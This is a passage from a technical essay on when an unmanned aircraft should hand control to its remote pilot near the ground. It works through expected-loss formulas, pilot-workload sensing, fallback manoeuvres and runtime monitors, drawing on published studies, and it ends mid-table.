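Confirmation changes the calculation because it separates pilots who do the wrong thing from pilots who do nothing. Let b be the chance of a wrong action, c the chance of no response in time, and q′ the chance that the fallback still succeeds after the wait. The expected loss from asking is

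b × L_H + c × [(1 − q′) × L_F + C].

If waiting does no harm, as when the aircraft is circling with plenty of fuel, q′ equals q. A pilot who never responds then adds no risk, so the only risk in asking is that the pilot does the wrong thing. With the original inputs, asking is worthwhile as long as fewer than 6% of the pilots who confirm do the wrong thing. The rate for the overloaded pilot in the example is 3%, which is below that limit.

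On the landing slope, waiting for the pilot to confirm makes a go-around less likely to succeed. Suppose it succeeds only 80% of the time if the aircraft waits until the last moment. At 30 metres, the expected loss from asking the pilot is about 5.6, compared with 17 for an immediate handover and 6 for an immediate go-around. At 15 metres, the expected loss from asking rises to 19, so the aircraft should start the go-around at once. The option of asking lowers the height below which the aircraft should go around immediately from 41 metres to about 29 metres.

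Confirmation has two weaknesses. It works only if the automation can keep flying safely during the wait, which a drone without position data may not be able to do. And a pilot may press the button by reflex without understanding the problem. Asking the pilot to choose an action, such as "go around" or "continue", would be a slightly better test of understanding than asking for an "accept", although it takes longer.

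Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, worked out a general version of this decision. The machine asks a person, waits up to a time T, and then decides for itself. If P(t) describes when the person is likely to respond, Q_H and Q_A are the quality of the human's and the machine's decisions, and W is the cost of delay, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no response by T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)].

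The best waiting time is the T that maximizes this value. W rises steeply during a landing approach, so the best T may be zero.

Scerri and colleagues had learned from software assistants that managed a research group's meetings. The first version sometimes waited indefinitely for its user's decision while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. After the researchers added a five-minute limit, one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting when the time ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. A time limit therefore helps only if the machine can make a good decision when the limit expires. An aircraft's fallback must still work at time T. The final version could plan several steps ahead, including postponing a meeting to give the user more time, much as an aircraft can hold before asking its pilot again.

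### When the pilot and the fallback fail together

When a handover requires confirmation, the fallback is a backup for a pilot who does not respond. The two chances of failure can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. In that case, if 15% of pilots do not respond in time and 5% of fallbacks fail, both would fail in 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.75%, of cases. Near the ground, however, the failures often have the same cause. Strong gusts make the pilot's work harder and the go-around less reliable, and a faulty height sensor can cause errors in both the pilot's display and the landing software.

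Suppose one request in ten comes in severe gusts, when 60% of pilots do not respond in time and 41% of fallbacks fail. In the other nine cases, the figures are 10% and 1%. The averages are still 15% and 5%, but the pilot and the fallback both fail in 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 2.6%, of cases. This is more than three times the 0.75% obtained by multiplying the averages.

The common causes also affect the basic rule, although it never multiplies p and q. An aircraft asks for help when something is wrong, so q measured in routine test flights is probably too high. The same trouble may be overloading the pilot, so p measured in calm simulator sessions is probably too high too. Designers need both values for situations where the aircraft asks for help. Estimating p during the flight is a separate problem, because the pilot's state changes from minute to minute.

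### Waiting for a delayed pilot in cruise

Tabassum and Bai's waiting rule for a drone in cruise resembles handover on confirmation, because the onboard computer can act if the pilot's command is late. But their method does not compare p with q. It is designed to let the pilot take part whenever that is safe, even if the pilot is unlikely to choose a better manoeuvre than the computer.

The system worked well by its own aim. Tabassum and Bai report that, in 10,000 simulated encounters with varying delays, the drone gave control to the computer because no pilot command had arrived 87,153 times without the system and 10,278 times with it. The computer overrode an available pilot command 7,564 times without the system and never with it. When a late command was no longer safe, the computer found a safe manoeuvre of the same type (horizontal or vertical) and in the same direction 84% of the time.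 In the remaining cases, it matched only the type.

The gain in safety is less clear. The average detour hardly changed, and the estimated probability of coming too close to the other aircraft rose by about a fifth, from 2.36 to 2.81 in ten million per flight hour. Tabassum and Bai note that both figures are in the "remote" risk category. A guidance program also helped the simulated pilot choose manoeuvres, and the pilot was never overloaded, so the simulations could not show what happens when p is low.

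For landing, the most useful part of the method is the check on late commands. A remote pilot's command may no longer be right by the time it arrives. A landing computer could likewise check whether the aircraft still has room to carry out the command and, if not, look for the nearest safe alternative. It would need reliable data on the aircraft's height and speed, which Watchkeeper's computer lacked in cloud.

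When waiting for the pilot adds no safety, it makes sense only if human involvement has value in itself. Comparing expected losses cannot determine whether it does.

### Should a human always have the final say?

Many researchers think a human should always have final authority. Inagaki calls this the principle of human-centred automation and traces it to Charles Billings and David Woods, two specialists in how people work with automated systems. One reason is that computers fail, through broken hardware, software errors or bad data. If an unreliable computer decides who is in control, the human has to watch the computer as well as the aircraft, which adds to their workload.

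Another reason is that people are still needed to handle situations that the designers did not anticipate (Inagaki, 2005, *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*). This is a serious objection to the expected-loss rule, because q comes from tests and simulations of failures that somebody thought of. For example, the software that registered a landing while Watchkeeper was at 325 feet would have had a high q the day before the crash.

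An accident that Inagaki describes shows both the strength and the limits of these arguments. In 1994 an Airbus A330 took off from Toulouse to test how its autopilot would cope with an engine failure. The autopilot calculated its climb while both engines were at full power. When the crew reduced one engine to idle eight seconds after take-off, the autopilot kept raising the nose to reach a climb rate that was no longer possible. The nose rose to 31.6 degrees. The captain switched off the autopilot, but too late to save the aircraft. The automation was wrong and the pilots had full authority to overrule it, but they did not understand soon enough what it was doing.

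The engineer William Rouse made a more general reply to the principle in 1988. In a passage that Inagaki quotes, he wrote that when people most need an aid, they "will have few resources to devote to interacting with the aid". Anyone with enough spare capacity to instruct and monitor the machine could probably do the task without it. The machine may therefore have to start helping without being asked.

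Inagaki's example is the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. After a ground warning, the pilot immediately pulled up and applied full thrust, but the speed brakes were still extended from the descent. Inagaki argues that an automatic system could have retracted them and prevented the crash, since nobody would want full thrust and speed brakes at the same time. The pilot had not noticed the problem and so did not ask for this help.

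Rouse was writing about people who need help from a machine, but the argument applies at least as strongly when an unmanned aircraft asks a pilot to take over. A pilot who is too busy to ask for help is also too busy to take on another aircraft, and may be too busy even to refuse it. A design that hands over control unless the pilot objects therefore fails when the pilot has the most reason to object.

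Experimental evidence is mixed on whether people should decide when to use automation. In studies that Inagaki reviews, Hancock and colleagues found that people managed one of several tasks more efficiently when they could make this choice. Harris and colleagues found that leaving the choice to people might work less well when the workload could change suddenly or unexpectedly, as it can during take-off and landing. They also found that tired people were less likely to switch the automation on, even when they were supposed to.

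Much of the disagreement disappears if designers separate handovers started by the aircraft from takeovers started by the pilot. Human final authority requires that the pilot can take control, but not that the aircraft gives it up unasked. Designers could therefore stop the aircraft from starting a handover below a certain height while still letting the pilot take over. This would not have prevented the Watchkeeper crash of 2018, in which the pilot stepped in and cut the engine, but it would let a pilot respond to failures that nobody foresaw.

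The human can also exercise authority in advance. Inagaki suggests that automation may act in an emergency without a command if the person approved such actions beforehand. A remote pilot could, for example, approve the minimum height for a handover before take-off, when there is time to think. Users of the meeting assistants wanted something similar, so Scerri and colleagues let them set fixed limits on what the software must or must not do. The Watchkeeper crew of 2015 also decided in advance when they selected the master override, but approval in advance is of little use if the pilot does not know how the fallback works.

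## How a system can estimate whether the pilot is able to respond

Whether a handover is worth the risk depends on p, the chance that the pilot responds correctly and in time. Nobody can observe p directly, so a system has to estimate it from measurements such as the aircraft's height, the pilot's heartbeat or the number of recent radio calls.

Engineers have worked on such estimates since the 1970s under the name adaptive automation, in which tasks shift between a person and a machine as conditions change. Usually, the machine takes over a task to relieve the person when their workload rises. Inagaki also gives a rule by which the machine passes a task to the person if their estimated workload is below a set value. For a remote pilot, this rule would block a handover whenever the estimate is too high.

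### Three kinds of trigger

A trigger is the condition that starts a shift of tasks. Inagaki sorts triggers into critical events, measurements of the person and models of the person.

A critical-event trigger uses data about the aircraft and its surroundings to produce a yes-or-no output. For example, a designer might block handovers whenever the aircraft is below 40 metres, assuming that any pilot would struggle there. This kind of trigger is the easiest to build because it needs no sensors on the pilot. But the same gusty landing may overload one pilot and not another, and the trigger treats both the same. The trigger also needs correct data about the event. A height rule would not have helped with the Watchkeeper whose lasers measured its height as less than a metre when it was over 300 feet up.

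A measurement trigger converts signals from the pilot's body or records of the pilot's performance into a score, or a label such as "high workload", and compares the result with a threshold. It can adapt to the individual, but a threshold that suits the average person may suit hardly anyone, because some people still have plenty of capacity at a score where others have reached their limit. Measurements also describe the recent past, so the warning may come after the pilot has needed help.

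A model predicts workload from the tasks ahead. In one common type, each task draws on certain mental resources, such as vision, hearing or speech, and the predicted workload rises when two tasks need the same one. The model can predict overload before it happens, but the prediction may be badly wrong. In the Wing evaluation, the model predicted overload, but the average workload estimated from the sensors was far below that level. An aircraft that relied on that model would never have handed control to the pilots, even though they were mostly watching a screen on which little was happening.

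In a review of adaptive automation for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) recommend that designers consider combining triggers, so that the system depends less on any one of them. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, a prototype assistant for air traffic controllers called CODA. CODA rates traffic, task load and the controller's mental state as low, medium or high, both now and for the near future. The traffic and task ratings are always available, but the mental state rating comes from sensors, and CODA uses it only when confidence in it is high enough.

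When that confidence is too low, CODA leaves more work to the controller. This is cautious for routine tasks such as changing an aircraft's radar code. During a drone landing, the same default would give control to a pilot whose state is unknown. A designer who borrows the method should therefore reverse the default and treat a missing or doubtful reading as "not ready".

### Heart, eyes and brain

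A chest strap can record heart rate and heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats. Mental effort tends to raise the rate and make the intervals more even. Yuan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot mental workload analysis in the A320 traffic pattern*, used four such features to classify workload in simulated airliner circuits, including take-off and landing. But the heart also responds to movement, speech and emotion, so a fast pulse alone does not show whether a pilot is overloaded.

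McGuire and Moshfeghi (2025), in *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment*, compared heart, eye and brain signals in real flight. Nine commercial pilots did tasks on a tablet, such as acknowledging warnings within five seconds, while another pilot flew the aircraft. Some flights were straight and level, and others were spiral descents at twice normal gravity. A classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, labelled each second of data as belonging to a mistake or not.

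The classifier worked best with brain signals. It was right 86.8% of the time for pilots whose data it had not learned from, and its accuracy in the air was close to that in the laboratory. With heart signals it was right 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance, and using longer stretches of 5 to 10 seconds did not help. McGuire and Moshfeghi suspect that the physical demands of flight masked the signal. A remote pilot at a desk would not have that problem, but heart rate variability would still be slow to measure, because ten seconds at 75 beats a minute contain only about 12 intervals between beats.

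The classifier was right 82.5% of the time when it used eye-movement data. This figure comes from only four pilots, because the others needed prescription glasses in flight and couldn't use the tracking equipment. A company that relied on similar equipment would need an alternative for many of its staff.

An eye-tracking camera can also record whether, in the last few seconds, the pilot has looked at the display of the aircraft that needs help, which may matter more for a handover. In an air traffic control simulation by Imants and de Greef, described by O'Hara and Higgins, some eye measures identified the task a person was doing and others reflected workload, but none did both. Even a good eye tracker cannot show whether the pilot has understood what is on the display.

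The classifier in McGuire and Moshfeghi's experiment detected mistakes after they had happened. Estimating workload before a mistake is a different problem. Van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues (2025), in *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System*, used a classifier trained on the brain signals of six military pilots to distinguish high from low workload. It had been right 78% of the time on data from those six pilots, but each estimate needed a 120-second recording. In the landing example, the aircraft descends about 190 metres in that time.

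| Signal | What the classifier looked for | Accuracy | Data for each estimate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain (McGuire and Moshfeghi) | Mistakes | 86.8% | 1 s | Real flight, 9 pilots, each left out of the training data in turn |
| Eyes (McGuire and Moshfeghi) | Mistakes | 82.5% | 1 s | Real flight, 4 pilots |
| Heart (McGuire and Moshfeghi) | Mistakes | 51.5% | 1–10 s | Real flight, 9 pilots |
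| Brain (van Weelden and colleagues) | High workload | 78% | 120 s | Simulator, 6 pilots |

Other systems are faster or more convenient. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Pilot's Mental Workload Using a Wireless EEG Headset*, used two-second stretches of data from simulated airfield circuits. Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring pilots' mental workload in real flight conditions using multinomial logistic regression*, recorded 22 pilots in real flight with only six dry electrodes, which need no gel. Some equipment might not have to touch the pilot. *Continuous Assessment of Mental Workload During Complex Human–Machine Interaction* (2025) combines bodily signals with the state of the machine and the pilot's use of the interface, both of which a drone control station already records.

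A high accuracy figure means little unless the classifier was tested on new people, because it can learn the peculiarities of one person's signals and then fail on a colleague. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers* (2026) cites an earlier system that reached 82.6% accuracy on pilots outside its training data, but in simulated flight, where most of this research has taken place. Systems are hard to compare because they use different sensors and definitions of high workload, so *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress* (2026) warns against reading its table of earlier results as a ranking.

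### Side tasks and readiness prompts

A system can also judge spare capacity by giving the pilot a minor task and timing the response. Kaber and colleagues did this in a 2005 experiment that O'Hara and Higgins describe. Students directed simulated air traffic and monitored a gauge when they had attention to spare. Automation took over part of the main task when they did badly at monitoring the gauge and withdrew when they improved. The automation helped more with gathering information and carrying out actions than with analysis and decisions.

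For a remote pilot, the side task could be something the job already includes, such as acknowledging routine messages. A slow answer would suggest that the pilot has little capacity left, but it might also mean that the pilot has sensibly put the landing first. An artificial side task is harder to justify close to the ground because it takes up attention the pilot may need.

A readiness prompt is more direct. As the aircraft starts its final descent, the control station displays the question "Are you ready to take over if needed?" If the pilot does not confirm within a few seconds, the automation treats the pilot as not ready. The prompt needs no sensors and tests part of the real response, because the pilot has to notice a message and act on it. The ground collision system on combat aircraft also uses the lack of a response to a warning to judge whether the pilot is able to respond.

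However, a pilot may press "yes" out of habit or overestimate how ready they are. The answer can also go out of date. If the pilot confirms at 100 metres and a sensor fails at 30 metres, the answer is 43 seconds old by then, and another drone may have raised an alarm in the meantime. Asking again would keep the answer current but add interruptions.

The time limit is another difficulty. In its most active mode, CODA took over a routine task unless the controller objected within 5 seconds. Experienced controllers who reviewed the prototype told Veyrié and colleagues that this was much too short and that "10 is better, 15 even better". Confirming readiness is different from objecting to a takeover, but both require a busy person to read a message and decide. On the landing slope, the aircraft descends 24 metres in 15 seconds.

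### Experiments in which overload switched on help

In 2007 Wilson and Russell published an experiment in which a system helped people control drones when it detected that they were overloaded. According to O'Hara and Higgins, participants controlled four simulated drones and followed set rules to find and identify targets to bomb. The system recorded brain signals, heart activity and eye movements to estimate each participant's state. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system slowed the targets and made messages about the drones' condition quicker to reach. Performance was 50% better with this help than without it.

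That figure reflects both the help itself and its timing, since slower targets are easier for anyone. An earlier experiment by Sebok and colleagues, also in the review, separated the two effects. Students did a tracking task, and one group got help whenever their brain signals showed high workload. A second group got help on the same schedule, regardless of their own workload, and a third got it at random times. The first group tracked best and reported the lowest workload, so the timing mattered.

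Other experiments adjusted automation according to the operator's performance, which avoids sensors on the body. In one, students supervised several unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles, and automatic target recognition came on when they missed too many changes on a map. They noticed more changes and reported lower workload than when it was always on, but their situation awareness was no better. Calhoun and colleagues found in 2012 that people supervising several drones analysed images faster and more accurately when the level of automation changed with their performance than when it stayed fixed. Differences in workload and situation awareness were not statistically significant.

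A performance trigger suits a pilot who is actively performing a task. A pilot who is only watching an automatic landing does almost nothing the system can score, so bodily signals remain attractive despite their problems.

The 2025 test by van Weelden and colleagues gives reason for caution about using such a system on new people. They applied their classifier to 15 other military pilots in a flight simulator. After each two-minute exercise, the simulator made the next one easier if the classifier estimated high workload and harder if it estimated low workload. Each pilot also flew a series that became harder step by step regardless of the estimate. Neither flight performance nor workload differed significantly between the two series, although a group of 15 is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

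For five of the 15 pilots, the classifier gave the same answer every time, whatever the difficulty, possibly because it was trained on pilots doing an extra listening task, whereas fog and missing instruments made the new exercises harder. It may have learned to recognise that kind of listening instead of workload in general. Van Weelden and colleagues recommend a short calibration for each pilot and training data from the task the system will be used for, which for a remote pilot means busy drone landings.

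All these experiments tested whether a machine should give help or change the difficulty, and a wrong estimate had mild consequences. They do not show that measured overload predicts whether a pilot can take over an aircraft within seconds. Part of the help in Wilson and Russell's experiment was extra time, which is hardly available on final approach.

### When most warnings are wrong

Suppose that 10% of landings overload the pilot. A detector has a sensitivity of 85%, so it gives a warning in 85% of the landings with overload. Its specificity is also 85%, so it stays silent in 85% of the others. Over 1,000 landings, the results are:

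| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot overloaded | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Pilot not overloaded | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Only 85 of the 220 warnings, or about 39%, are correct. Most are false because landings without overload are nine times as common as landings with it. The detector is much more reliable when it gives no warning, since the pilot is overloaded in only 15 of those 780 landings, or about 2%.

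The problem gets worse when the event is rarer. In McGuire and Moshfeghi's data, half of the samples came from mistakes. Their results for new pilots imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 13%. If a pilot made a mistake in only one second in a hundred, about 6% of the alarms would be correct, and a false alarm would occur about every eight seconds.

A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth obeying, because a missed overload can do more harm than a false alarm. When the detector decides whether the aircraft may hand over, a false alarm keeps control from a pilot who could have helped, and a missed overload gives control to one who probably cannot. In the previous section's example, at 30 metres, the go-around has an expected loss of 6 units and handing over to the overloaded pilot has an expected loss of 17. A pilot who responds as quickly as an undistracted driver would nearly always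 be in time, so handing over would have an expected loss of only 3, from the 3% chance of a wrong action.

A false alarm therefore adds 6 − 3 = 3 units of loss, and a missed overload adds 17 − 6 = 11. After a warning, the average loss from handing over is 0.39 × 17 + 0.61 × 3, or about 8.4, which is more than the loss of 6 from a go-around. Going around after a warning gives the lower average loss as long as more than about 21% of warnings are right.

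| Policy at 30 metres | Average expected loss |
|---|---|
| Always go around | 6.0 |
| Always hand over | 4.4 |
| Hand over unless the detector warns | 3.9 |
| Hand over unless the pilot is overloaded (perfect detector) | 3.3 |

The imperfect detector achieves about half of the possible improvement over always handing control to the pilot, but this result depends on the fallback. If the aircraft has lost its position data and a go-around has an expected loss of 71, handing over is better even when the pilot is overloaded, and a false alarm becomes the more harmful error. The warning threshold should therefore depend on the fault as well as the pilot.

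Asking the pilot to confirm may work better than measuring the pilot's state. When the aircraft handed over control only after confirmation, the expected loss at 30 metres was 5.6 for the overloaded pilot, and it would still be about 3 for the quick pilot. If the aircraft always asks, the average is 0.1 × 5.6 + 0.9 × 3, or about 3.3, the same as with the perfect detector. This assumes that the automation can fly safely while it waits and that a late go-around still works 80% of the time. If so, a designer can gain more from a confirm button than from a brain-signal headset.

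### A fixed height or a live estimate

With the satellite link in the example, a live estimate of the pilot's state can change the decision only while the aircraft descends from 41 to about 18 metres, which takes about 14 seconds. Between these heights, an immediate handover is better than a go-around if the quick pilot is on duty, but not if the overloaded pilot is. Above 41 metres the aircraft can hand over to either pilot, and below 18 metres it should go around whoever is on duty.

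An estimate that needs two minutes of data is too slow for this, while one that needs two seconds is fast enough but produces seven results in 14 seconds. If each result has an independent 15% chance of being a false alarm, a pilot who is not overloaded has a 68% chance of triggering at least one. Permission to hand over could then change several times during a single descent. Wilson and Russell warned that such rapid changes may interfere with the task, and O'Hara and Higgins add that people are poor at keeping track of mode changes.

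To prevent rapid switching, CODA uses separate thresholds for switching up and down, and requires a condition to last for a minimum time before the mode changes. For example, a drone system might block handovers when the workload score reaches 70 and allow them again only after the score has stayed below 50 for ten seconds. Readings that fluctuate between 68 and 72 would then cause one change instead of many. But ten seconds is most of the 14 seconds available, so on the landing slope it would be simpler to decide once, before the descent, and keep to that decision unless the pilot takes control.

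A fixed height limit avoids these delays. The aircraft can apply it using its own data even if the control link has failed, whereas sensor readings from the pilot's station have to cross that link. Pilots can also learn the limit and practise with it. The controllers who reviewed CODA wanted to see mode changes about five minutes ahead, and a height limit comes close to this because the pilot knows before the approach when it will apply.

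Some pilots may also refuse to wear the sensors, or resent them. Inagaki notes that not everyone welcomes constant monitoring. Pilots could reasonably worry that an employer would use a record of their stress to judge their fitness for the job. One pilot in van Weelden and colleagues' study found the headset, electrode cap and headphones slightly uncomfortable even in a short experiment. The controllers who reviewed CODA would accept a plain fatigue alert, with details on request, but warned that too much information about their own state could distract them. They also suggested alerting a supervisor, which would help an overloaded pilot but might make the monitoring less welcome.

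A fixed height limit does not account for the pilot's state when the aircraft is above it. A limit of 41 metres would allow a handover at 60 metres even to a pilot too overloaded to notice the request. Higher up, the system has more time to estimate whether the pilot can respond, and a false alarm does less harm if the aircraft can circle and repeat the request.

The two methods therefore work best together, with the fixed limit taking priority. A live estimate could block a handover above the limit, but an estimate that the pilot can respond should not permit a handover below it. Similarly, CODA's estimate of mental state can support a shift of work but cannot override the limits on which tasks may move.

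## What the aircraft can do instead of handing over at once

If the aircraft is not allowed to hand over control below a certain height, it needs something else to do there. Its options depend on its height, its remaining energy, which parts still work, and whether it needs forward speed to stay in the air. A fixed-wing aircraft needs that speed, whereas a multirotor can hover but falls as soon as it loses thrust.

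### Fallback manoeuvres from take-off to landing

During the take-off run, a fixed-wing aircraft can cut its engine and brake. It needs working brakes or an arresting cable, steering, a correct speed reading and enough runway. At 60 knots, an aircraft that slows by 3 metres per second every second needs about 160 metres to stop. Each second of delay adds 31 metres, so an onboard computer that reacts faster than a remote pilot can abort later in the run and still stop in time. Above decision speed, too little runway is left to stop, and an aircraft launched by catapult has to fly.

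To keep climbing, the aircraft needs engine power and a reliable measurement of its attitude, meaning its pitch and bank. The PX4 autopilot can keep climbing with level wings after it loses its position, because the climb doesn't require an exact position. The Reaper that lost engine power 14 seconds after take-off could only make a forced landing.

A go-around needs the same equipment and enough height to stop the descent. The aircraft in the landing example sinks at 1.6 metres per second and takes 3 seconds to stop sinking, so it loses at most about 5 metres. If a downdraught has raised the sink rate to 4 metres per second, the aircraft may lose 12 metres, so it could hit the ground if it starts a go-around at 10 metres.

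Once the aircraft is safely away from the ground, it can hold, return or divert:

- A hold needs free airspace, enough energy, and position data good enough to stay in one area. It must end while the aircraft still has the fuel or battery charge to land.
- A return also needs a clear path home and enough energy for the wind. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second covers a kilometre in 67 seconds in still air, but takes 200 seconds against a wind of 10 metres per second.
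- A diversion to another site makes sense if fog or an obstacle has closed the first one. The aircraft needs a stored list of sites, equipment that can guide it down there, and some assurance that nobody is standing on the landing area.

An emergency landing means abandoning the planned site and often losing the aircraft. A fixed-wing aircraft without engine power can still steer and glide. If it glides 10 metres forward for each metre of height it loses, an aircraft at 60 metres can reach a field 600 metres away, minus the distance lost in turns. At 15 metres, it has almost no choice of field.

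A parachute needs enough height to open, stopped propellers and a release that works without the main computer. A multirotor that falls freely for 2 seconds before its parachute opens loses about 20 metres of height. If it then descends from 50 metres at 5 metres per second, a wind of the same speed carries it 50 metres sideways before it lands.

The last resort is to end the flight by cutting the motors. This can be done at any height if the command or an onboard trigger still works, but it does not protect anything on board. It is meant to keep an uncontrolled aircraft from reaching people or other traffic, although it endangers anyone directly below.

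| Situation | Fixed-wing aircraft | Multirotor |
|---|---|---|
| Fault just after leaving the ground | Usually has to keep climbing | Can often land again at once |
| Fault on final approach | Go-around, if enough height is left | Stop, hover or climb straight up |
| Waiting for the pilot | Circles, needing a space about 340 m wide at 60 knots and 30 degrees of bank | Hovers in one place, but uses its battery quickly |
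| Position data lost | Can climb and fly level | Stays level but drifts with the wind |
| All thrust lost | Glides | Falls, unless a parachute opens in time |

A multirotor with good position data can stop at 15 metres and give its pilot a minute to think, while a fixed-wing aircraft at that height has to go around within seconds. A height limit for handovers that suits one type may therefore be wrong for the other.

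### How a runtime monitor triggers a fallback

A runtime monitor is software that checks during flight whether a component is working within the conditions it was designed for. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes monitors for aircraft made by Volocopter, a German company. An engineer writes rules in a formal language, and software translates them into a monitor that runs alongside the aircraft's other systems. The monitor receives sensor readings as streams of data, calculates further streams from them, and fires a trigger when a condition becomes true.

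In one simple example, a monitor calculates the average altitude over the last minute, updates it every second, and warns the pilot if it is above 300. That would be much too slow for a landing, because the aircraft in the landing example descends 97 metres in a minute. A shorter average responds sooner but lets through more false readings. The Volocopter monitor that detects the phase of flight averages its signals over one second.

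Other rules check the backup systems. Several remote-control computers on the aircraft receive the pilot's commands. If one loses its connection to the main controller, it must switch to the secondary controller within 200 milliseconds, or the monitor reports a fault. Another monitor calculates how close the aircraft is to the edge of its permitted area and estimates how long it will take to reach the edge, so that a response can begin beforehand.

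Another rule has the monitor check the positions that other aircraft broadcast by radio against a second sensor, because an attacker could fake the broadcasts. A similar check, such as not registering a touchdown while the barometric height was above 50 metres, would have stopped Watchkeeper from falsely registering a landing at 325 feet.

In Volocopter's test flights with a cargo drone, the monitors sent their results to the remote pilot's ground station. Baumeister and colleagues name automatic responses as a possible next step. Until a monitor can start a fallback by itself, the pilot gets a better warning but still has to respond.

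The next design choice is how the monitor should intervene. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses this choice for a planned test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft in formation behind a crewed one. (The lead author is not the Hobbs who reviewed remote flying.) A separate safety system checks each command before it reaches the controls and can intervene in three ways. A filtering system changes the command slightly. A switching system flies a prepared manoeuvre and then returns control to the network. A latched system keeps control for longer, until the aircraft meets set conditions.

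The planned test would use a filter. If u_des is the command that the network wants and u is the command that the aircraft carries out, the filter chooses

the u that minimises ‖u_des − u‖², subject to every safety constraint.

The aircraft stays as close to the network's command as safety allows. These small corrections could keep a landing aircraft on its glide slope. Once the aircraft begins a go-around, it should continue it even if the faulty reading that triggered it disappears. Otherwise, it might switch back and forth between landing and going around near the ground.

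A monitor must also act before the aircraft breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is still at the minimum distance from its leader but is closing too fast to avoid a collision. On a landing approach, the aircraft similarly needs

height > sink rate × time needed to stop sinking + safety margin.

If the aircraft is at 10 metres and sinking at 4 metres per second, and a go-around needs 3 seconds, it needs at least 12 metres of height. It is already too late for the monitor to order a go-around, even though the aircraft has not hit anything.

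### Choosing a landing spot or opening the parachute

A drone that cannot continue over a city might open its parachute at once or look for a better place first. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, ran an early test of these two choices. Their software worked from a single picture taken about 50 metres up:

1. A neural network labels every part of the picture, for example as road, building, moving car, tree or low vegetation.
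2. The software discards any spot with a road, car or building too close to it and ranks the others by how dangerous they look.
3. A monitor examines the best spot again at full resolution. If it now finds a road, car or building there, it rejects the spot and examines the next one.
4. The drone flies to the first spot that passes and opens its parachute there. If none passes, it stops its motors and opens the parachute where it is.

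To compare the choices, Guerin and colleagues gave each spot a hazard score. A spot that really contained a road, car or building scored 1, and all others scored between 0 and 0.5. The gains below are average reductions in this score over 70 pictures, compared with opening the parachute at once.

| Picture | Gain from choosing a spot | Further gain from the monitor | Unsafe spots rejected | Safe spots wrongly rejected |
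|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.50 | 0.14 | 82% | 11% |
| Fog | 0.33 | 0.10 | 66% | 20% |
| Motion blur | 0.32 | 0.03 | 94% | 51% |

Looking for a landing spot was clearly better than opening the parachute at once, even in bad pictures. The monitor helped too, although in fog it accepted a third of the unsafe spots it examined. In blurred pictures it rejected nearly all the unsafe spots but also half of the safe ones, so the final choice hardly improved. A more elaborate monitor, which ran the network ten times on each spot, took about 35 seconds per clear picture instead of 2 and made almost no difference.

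The scores do not translate into numbers of injuries, and the test used still pictures, so no drone had to reach the spot it chose. A multirotor without thrust could not fly to that spot. Just after take-off, a drone may be below 50 metres, where the camera sees less ground and the parachute has less time to open. The method is therefore most useful when the drone has climbed away from its take-off point and still has control.

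### Monitoring a landing by camera

In a later study, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), the same three researchers and two colleagues turned to aircraft that find the runway with a camera. They tested a neural network that draws a box around the runway, using 2,212 computer-generated pictures of 79 runways that were not in its training data. They applied a strict standard, counting a box as an error if it matched the true one by less than 70%.

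Three monitors were meant to catch the errors. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the normal range for an approach. The second checked for images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or edges. The third compared the network's internal values with those from runways it had detected correctly.

The last column of this table follows from their results:

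| Monitor | Errors caught, as a share of all pictures | Correct detections rejected, as a share of all pictures | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Flight conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unusual picture | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about 48% of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all pictures. Rejecting 41% of the pictures at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the accepted pictures were only slightly more reliable than the full set. If the aircraft took one picture per approach and went around whenever that picture was rejected, it would break off 41 approaches in 100, 31 of them unnecessarily. Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with these monitors are not available often enough for safety-critical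 use.

The monitors were deliberately simple, and the second one worked much better on damaged pictures. With medium noise, the network was wrong 60% of the time, and the monitor rejected every picture. But it largely missed another kind of damage, which made pictures look as if they were seen through frosted glass. At medium strength, this damage made the network wrong in 39% of pictures, and the monitor caught errors in only 6%.

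A real aircraft would take many pictures on one approach, so it could ignore a single odd result. But successive pictures show the same runway in the same light, so the network may make the same mistake in all of them. Comparing the results with satellite navigation would be a more independent check. For now, a designer who relies on a camera cannot assume that the aircraft will detect when the network's results are unreliable.

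### When the fault also disables the fallback

The main objection to fallback manoeuvres is that the fault that causes a take-over request may also make the fallback fail. For example, an F-16 that crashed in South Korea had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In less than 30 seconds it lost several essential systems, including its navigation system and the automatic ground collision avoidance that could have pulled it up. Investigators could not determine what caused the electrical failure.

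The objection is strongest for faults of that kind and weaker for others:

| Fault | What the aircraft can usually still do | What a remote pilot could add |
|---|---|---|
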